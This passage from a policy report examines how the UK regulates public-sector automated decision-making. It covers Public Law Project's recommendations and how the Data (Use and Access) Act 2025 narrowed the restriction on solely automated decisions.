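This last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The question combined two propositions, and neither mentioned government regulating itself. The consultation was also evidently not a poll of the people PLP works for. The published list of respondents includes easyJet, Mastercard and the British Pest Control Association but no group that represents benefit claimants or migrants, although the list covers only the online survey and such groups may have replied by email.

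The government kept the scheme non-statutory. It still expected to introduce the duty on regulators eventually, but said waiting allowed "critical adaptability" and a rushed duty could disrupt responsible innovation. Some respondents had made the same argument. The government gave regulators £10 million to improve their expertise and promised to look for gaps in their powers.

The government replied that regulators were already applying the principle on redress and that it was still studying who should be liable when AI causes harm. As a first step, it was considering binding requirements for companies that develop highly capable general-purpose AI. Such rules might help when a public body uses a chatbot built on one of these models, but they would not help the man in the example if the department had built a small fraud model from its own records.

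### The position in 2026

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation, but again for the developers of the most powerful models. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no bill had appeared more than two years later. A bill might not have helped PLP's clients much, since the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a witness in evidence published by UK Parliament.

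Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had dismissed the white paper's principles as "toothless exhortation". In September 2024 he introduced a private member's bill that would have required public authorities to assess the impact of their algorithmic systems and meet transparency standards, much as PLP had proposed. The Lords debated it that December, but Parliament had not passed it when the session ended in 2026, so it lapsed.

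Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since reached conclusions close to PLP's. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the law "patchy and confused" and found gaps that left people without redress. It recommended an AI bill and a new regulator. As Rijo describes the proposals, organisations would have to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need advance approval, and the law would ban the most dangerous uses, such as software that infers people's emotions.

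The committee blames technology companies more than PLP did. It argues that developers pass legal responsibility on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have less power and fewer resources. This is a fair description of small councils, but it fits large government departments less well because they can negotiate their contracts and often design their own tools.

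Money would be a problem for any regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities involving AI, and none is dedicated to it. At the February 2026 committee hearing it covers, regulators warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. This supports PLP's insistence on proper funding, but it also counts against creating a new body, which would compete with existing regulators for the same few specialists.

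The most promising official work is at the Law Commission, which added public-sector ADM to its programme in September 2025. The Commission agreed with much of PLP's diagnosis. It wrote that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of ADM and that judicial review is "not well-suited" to examining such decisions. It is not even clear whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system for a particular statutory task. The Commission plans to study the main systems and legal obstacles before considering solutions, which could be a general legal framework, reforms for particular departments or only a guide to good practice. Ministers can ignore its advice, as they did with its 2003 and 2004 reports on compulsory purchase.

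PLP is also researching the lack of case law it had complained about. Its *Public law litigation in the automated state* still describes "a lack of judicial scrutiny". The Nuffield Foundation is funding PLP's researchers to map the judicial reviews that concern ADM and interview lawyers and claimants, to establish what information people need to bring a case and when they need it.

Lawyers can also try to adapt older principles. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the new safeguards for solely automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. Huq proposes to fill this gap with a principle from a 1976 case. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools, but the House of Lords found that he had not properly established whether the council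 could still select grammar school pupils in time. Under this principle, an authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information its decision requires. Huq argues that when officials rely heavily on an AI recommendation, these steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

The argument would suit the man whose benefit stopped, since the official may have known nothing about how often the software was wrong. But courts largely let authorities decide how much to investigate, so the man would have to show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough about the tool to act on the flag.

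## What did PLP seek in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and what became law?

Public Law Project (PLP) wanted the Data (Use and Access) Bill to keep a general restriction on computers making important decisions about people without human involvement. Parliament kept the restriction only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, and it adopted none of the six changes PLP recommended in 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

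### The old restriction

Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision if it had a legal effect on them or affected them about as seriously. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan would usually qualify. An organisation could still automate such a decision if the person had explicitly consented, if it was necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorised it and protected their rights. The third exception mattered most to public authorities, because they rarely rely on contract or consent to decide benefit or immigration cases.

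Even when an exception applied, the person could put their side of the case, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. If the organisation relied on a law, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also required it to tell the person about the decision in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then had a month to ask for a new decision. Stricter conditions applied to special category data, which includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation.

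The 2023 white paper's own principles had no legal force, and it relied on existing laws such as the UK GDPR to protect people. But ministers were already taking the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) through Parliament, and it would have cut back Article 22 of the UK GDPR. PLP pointed this out in its response to the white paper. This was one of PLP's better arguments, because a government that leaves protection to existing law cannot easily justify weakening that law at the same time.

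### The bill that lapsed

The Scottish National Party tried to remove the automated decision-making clause from the DPDI Bill in late 2023, but MPs voted 279 to 37 to keep it, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023). PLP then joined JUSTICE, a law reform organisation, in lobbying the House of Lords. In *Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making in the Public Sector* (2024), JUSTICE and PLP asked for a statutory transparency standard and a duty on public bodies to have due regard to using automated systems responsibly and minimising harm.

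The proposed duty included the white paper's five principles and would have applied them directly to the state, which the white paper had not done. Public bodies would have had to assess the impact of each system under a framework set by the minister. The duty would have covered contractors doing public work, systems that use no personal data and, most importantly, decisions that software only helps an official make. It was modelled on the public sector equality duty, so it would have shared that duty's weakness of requiring only proper consideration.

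None of this had become law when the DPDI Bill lapsed at the 2024 election, and Labour's DUA Bill kept much of the earlier bill's approach to automated decisions.

### A narrower restriction

Clause 80 of the DUA Bill, now section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone.

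Article 22B made the change PLP most opposed. It restricts solely automated decisions only if they rely at least partly on special category data. An organisation then needs the person's explicit consent. Without consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. An organisation using other kinds of data can normally automate a significant decision without meeting these conditions, but must still have a lawful reason to use the data and provide safeguards.

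Public Law Project's first recommendation in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* was to apply Article 22B to every significant decision. It argued that what matters to people is how a decision affects them, whatever data it used. It also accused ministers of glossing over the change. Baroness Jones, the minister, had told peers that clause 80 was an attempt to ensure that "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine". PLP was right to object, because the clause did the opposite for decisions that use ordinary data.

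PLP also signed a joint letter to MPs, *Data Use and Access Bill* (Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the new law would remove a reason for organisations to examine their automation plans early. Under the old law, an organisation had to work out in advance which exception allowed it to automate a decision. Without that requirement, it may discover that its safeguards are poor only after the system has started making decisions about people.

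PLP's recommendation would not have covered the most common public-sector cases, in which software advises and an official decides. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, wanted Parliament to go further and extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, as delli Santi (2025) recommended in *Briefing*. PLP's 2025 proposals on clause 80 were more modest than those it made in 2024, when it asked for a duty covering such decisions.

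### Discrimination without sensitive data

The government accepted in its impact assessment that allowing fully automated decisions in more cases created a risk of discrimination, but said keeping the restriction for special category data would reduce that risk. PLP replied that automated decisions can be discriminatory without using such data, because an ordinary fact about someone can stand in for a sensitive one.

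In an invented example, a department's software suspends the benefits of 10% of claimants in one postcode area and 2% in another. Each area has 1,000 claimants, of whom 700 in the first and 100 in the second belong to an ethnic minority. If minority and other claimants in the same area are suspended at the same rate, the software suspends the benefits of 70 + 2 = 72 of the 800 minority claimants (9%) and 30 + 18 = 48 of the other 1,200 (4%). Minority claimants are more than twice as likely to have their benefits suspended, although the software has no information about anyone's ethnic origin.

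PLP cited the A-level grading algorithm and the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI as harmful tools that did not use sensitive data. Viscount Colville gave a stronger British example in the Lords debate of 16 December 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024*, 2024). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had analysed its model for spotting fraud in applications for benefit advances. For every protected characteristic it examined, including age, marital status and disability, it found differences in who was most likely to be wrongly referred. Age and marital status are not special category data, so Article 22B would not restrict a decision that used them openly. DWP said the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, but it had published too little for outsiders to check.

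PLP's argument has two limits. The Equality Act still forbids unlawful discrimination, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Special category data also includes data "revealing" ethnic origin, so a lawyer could argue that a very close proxy falls within Article 22B. Neither point would help a claimant much in the invented example, because a postcode is probably too weakly linked to ethnic origin to count as revealing it, and the claimant would need figures for both areas to discover the difference.

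### A suspended payment under both laws

PLP gave the example of DWP suspending someone's Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, because a computer predicts they might be committing fraud. No official looks at the case before the money stops. The table shows how data protection law treats this example and some variations.

| How DWP suspends the payment | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
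|---|---|---|
| Software alone, using ordinary data | Only if a law authorised it, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Software alone, partly using health data | Only if a law authorised it and there was a substantial public interest, with safeguards | Much the same |
| An official approves the software's result without considering it | Same as software alone | Same as software alone |
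| An official considers the case properly | Article 22 did not apply | The new articles do not apply |

The change in the first row may be smaller than it looks. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 has long allowed a computer to make many benefit decisions in place of an official. DWP could have argued that this authorised an automatic suspension even under the old Article 22. The claimant could have replied that in 1998 Parliament was thinking of computers that calculate entitlements, not ones that predict dishonesty. So she could at least have argued that the suspension was unlawful from the start. The new Article 22B removes that argument for ordinary data.

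PLP quoted several DWP documents saying that the department keeps humans involved in its fraud detection. But for decisions using ordinary data, human involvement is now mostly a matter of departmental policy, which ministers can change without asking Parliament. Ministers would still need a legal power to let a computer make a particular decision, and the Law Commission has found that the law on this is often unclear.

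### The case for the change

Ministers presented clause 80 as a clarification. Baroness Jones said the new Article 22C would set out the existing safeguards "much more clearly", and the government argued that the definition in Article 22A would stop organisations from escaping the rules by having someone rubber-stamp a computer's decision. This was an improvement, since the word "meaningful" had previously appeared only in guidance. Organisations that are unsure whether a rule covers them may also avoid automation that would help people, such as a system that approves straightforward claims at once.

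The technology trade body techUK agreed. Its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) favoured regulating according to risk and quoted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)'s view that the bill "strikes a good balance". techUK also accepted that a right to human review is essential for significant decisions.

Most of techUK's examples do not show why the law had to change. Faster logins, personalised services and letter sorting would rarely have affected anyone seriously enough to come under Article 22. DWP estimates that its fraud models could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31, which is more impressive, but if officials make the final decisions, as DWP says, the old law allowed those models too. The reform matters mainly for significant decisions that no human considers, and techUK offered much less evidence about their benefits.

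### Telling people what happened

Article 22C sets out safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. PLP thought this was worse than the old law in one respect, because the bill repealed section 14 of the Data Protection Act, which required organisations to notify people promptly in writing. An organisation might put a general statement in an obscure online privacy notice and claim to have complied.

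PLP's second recommendation was to specify when people must receive the information and to require a personal explanation of how and why the computer reached its decision. The Act does neither, though it refers to information about decisions "taken in relation to the data subject", which makes a purely general notice hard to defend. DWP could still tell the claimant that a computer suspended her payment without telling her why, so she would not know what to dispute.

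Several peers wanted explanations too. Lord Lucas said his daughter's friends were receiving hundreds of unexplained rejections for their first jobs, and argued that a machine could give everyone reasons, which a busy recruiter has no time to do. But a complex model's decision may have no short explanation that a rejected applicant could use.

Different rules apply to the police, who can withhold the information and the other safeguards if, for example, providing them would prejudice a criminal investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected may never learn that a computer made the original decision, so they depend entirely on the quality of that private review.

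### What counts as human involvement

All these protections apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If DWP can show that an official was meaningfully involved, the suspended claimant loses the safeguards in Article 22C and any protection from Article 22B. PLP noted that an official may not understand the system, may lack the authority or time to disagree with it, or may trust it too much.

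Courts elsewhere have ruled on how much human involvement stops a decision from being solely automated. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice found that a credit score produced by one company could itself be a solely automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily enough. A Dutch court reached a similar view about Uber's dismissal of drivers after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Staff had taken part, but the court thought their role was little more than "a purely symbolic act". British courts do not have to follow either ruling, but they may find the reasoning useful.

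PLP's third recommendation was a minimum standard that ministers could not alter. The reviewer would have to be competent and trained, understand the data well enough to analyse it, and have the authority to change the decision. PLP took this standard from an amendment Baroness Jones had proposed to the DPDI Bill when Labour was in opposition. In December 2024, when she was the minister, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones put the same amendment to her.

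The government no longer wanted the definition in the bill. Lord Vallance, the science minister, argued in January 2025 that when involvement becomes meaningful depends on context, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. He added that ICO guidance already expected a reviewer to have the discretion to change the decision. His argument about context is a reasonable objection to a detailed definition, but a weak one to Labour's own wording, which left plenty of room for context. It is hard to think of a case in which a reviewer without the authority to change a decision is meaningfully involved in it.

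### Powers for ministers

Article 22D allows the minister to make regulations declaring whether particular cases have meaningful human involvement. The minister can also declare which decisions have a "similarly significant effect" and add to the safeguards. PLP's fourth recommendation was to remove the power over significant effects, because it feared that a minister might use it to treat an interim step, such as suspending Universal Credit during an investigation, as insignificant.

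The example does not fit the power very well. The minister can redefine only effects that are similar to legal ones, and suspending money someone is legally entitled to is arguably a legal effect itself. The power is more dangerous for earlier steps, such as selecting someone for an investigation that delays their claim for weeks.

PLP also exaggerated when it wrote that ministers could redefine human involvement "in the absence of Parliamentary scrutiny". Both Houses must approve the regulations, and Lord Vallance said that ministers must consult the ICO first. But Parliament cannot amend regulations and very rarely rejects them. Although Article 22D prevents ministers from rewriting the safeguards in Article 22C, ministers could avoid those safeguards by declaring that a brief check by an official is enough human involvement. The joint letter warned about this, and nothing in the Act clearly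 rules it out.

PLP's final recommendation was to remove clauses 70(4) and 71(5), which let ministers add to two lists by regulation. Both clauses kept their numbers in the Act. Section 70 creates a list of approved purposes, called recognised legitimate interests, for which organisations can use personal data without weighing their interests against the person's. Section 71 lists new purposes for which organisations can reuse data they already hold. A Lords committee that examines such powers had already called these two inappropriate and recommended removing them. PLP also quoted the government's own Attorney General, who had recently criticised "excessive reliance on delegated powers".

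These powers affect automated decisions only indirectly, by widening the range of data that organisations can use. Article 22B slightly limits this effect by barring solely automated significant decisions that rely on a recognised legitimate interest. PLP objected mainly on constitutional grounds, because Parliament has less control over basic rules about personal data if ministers can change them by regulation.

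### How Parliament decided

The Lords considered clause 80 again on 21 January 2025. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025) contains several proposals close to PLP's, mostly from Lord Clement-Jones. These would have removed the minister's power over human involvement, required an official definition within six months and deleted the powers in clauses 70 and 71. Another would have extended the safeguards to decisions that were "predominantly" automated. Lord Vallance objected that this would make it unclear when the safeguards applied and might discourage useful systems. None of these changes is in the Act.

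Only one amendment to clause 80 went to a vote that day. Viscount Camrose, a former technology minister in the Conservative government, wanted AI used in automated decisions to have due regard to the white paper's five principles. His party had declined to give those principles legal force when it was in power. Peers rejected the amendment by 112 votes to 79, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The amendment was badly drafted because it placed the duty on "the AI programme", which cannot be sued, rather than on the organisation using it.

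Lord Clement-Jones had also proposed deleting clause 80, to press the government for commitments. He dropped the proposal after Lord Vallance promised to make the ICO write a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions. This was the main concession that critics of the clause won. PLP and the other signatories of the joint letter told MPs that it was not enough, because a code can explain the law but cannot restore a restriction that Parliament has removed.

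The committee of MPs that received PLP's evidence on the bill began work on 4 March 2025, according to Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The bill became law on 19 June, and the powers to make regulations took effect automatically, according to the government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* (2025). Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under Article 22D yet.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026 brought the rest of section 80 into force on 5 February 2026, along with sections 70 and 71. The old safeguards in section 14 now apply only to decisions taken before that date, such as an automated decision on 4 February to stop a claimant's payment.

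*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change in the law as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The ICO began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026, and could use it to tell organisations that a reviewer needs training, time and the authority to disagree with the computer. That would give PLP much of what it wanted from its third recommendation. But a minister could still override the guidance by making regulations that set a lower standard.
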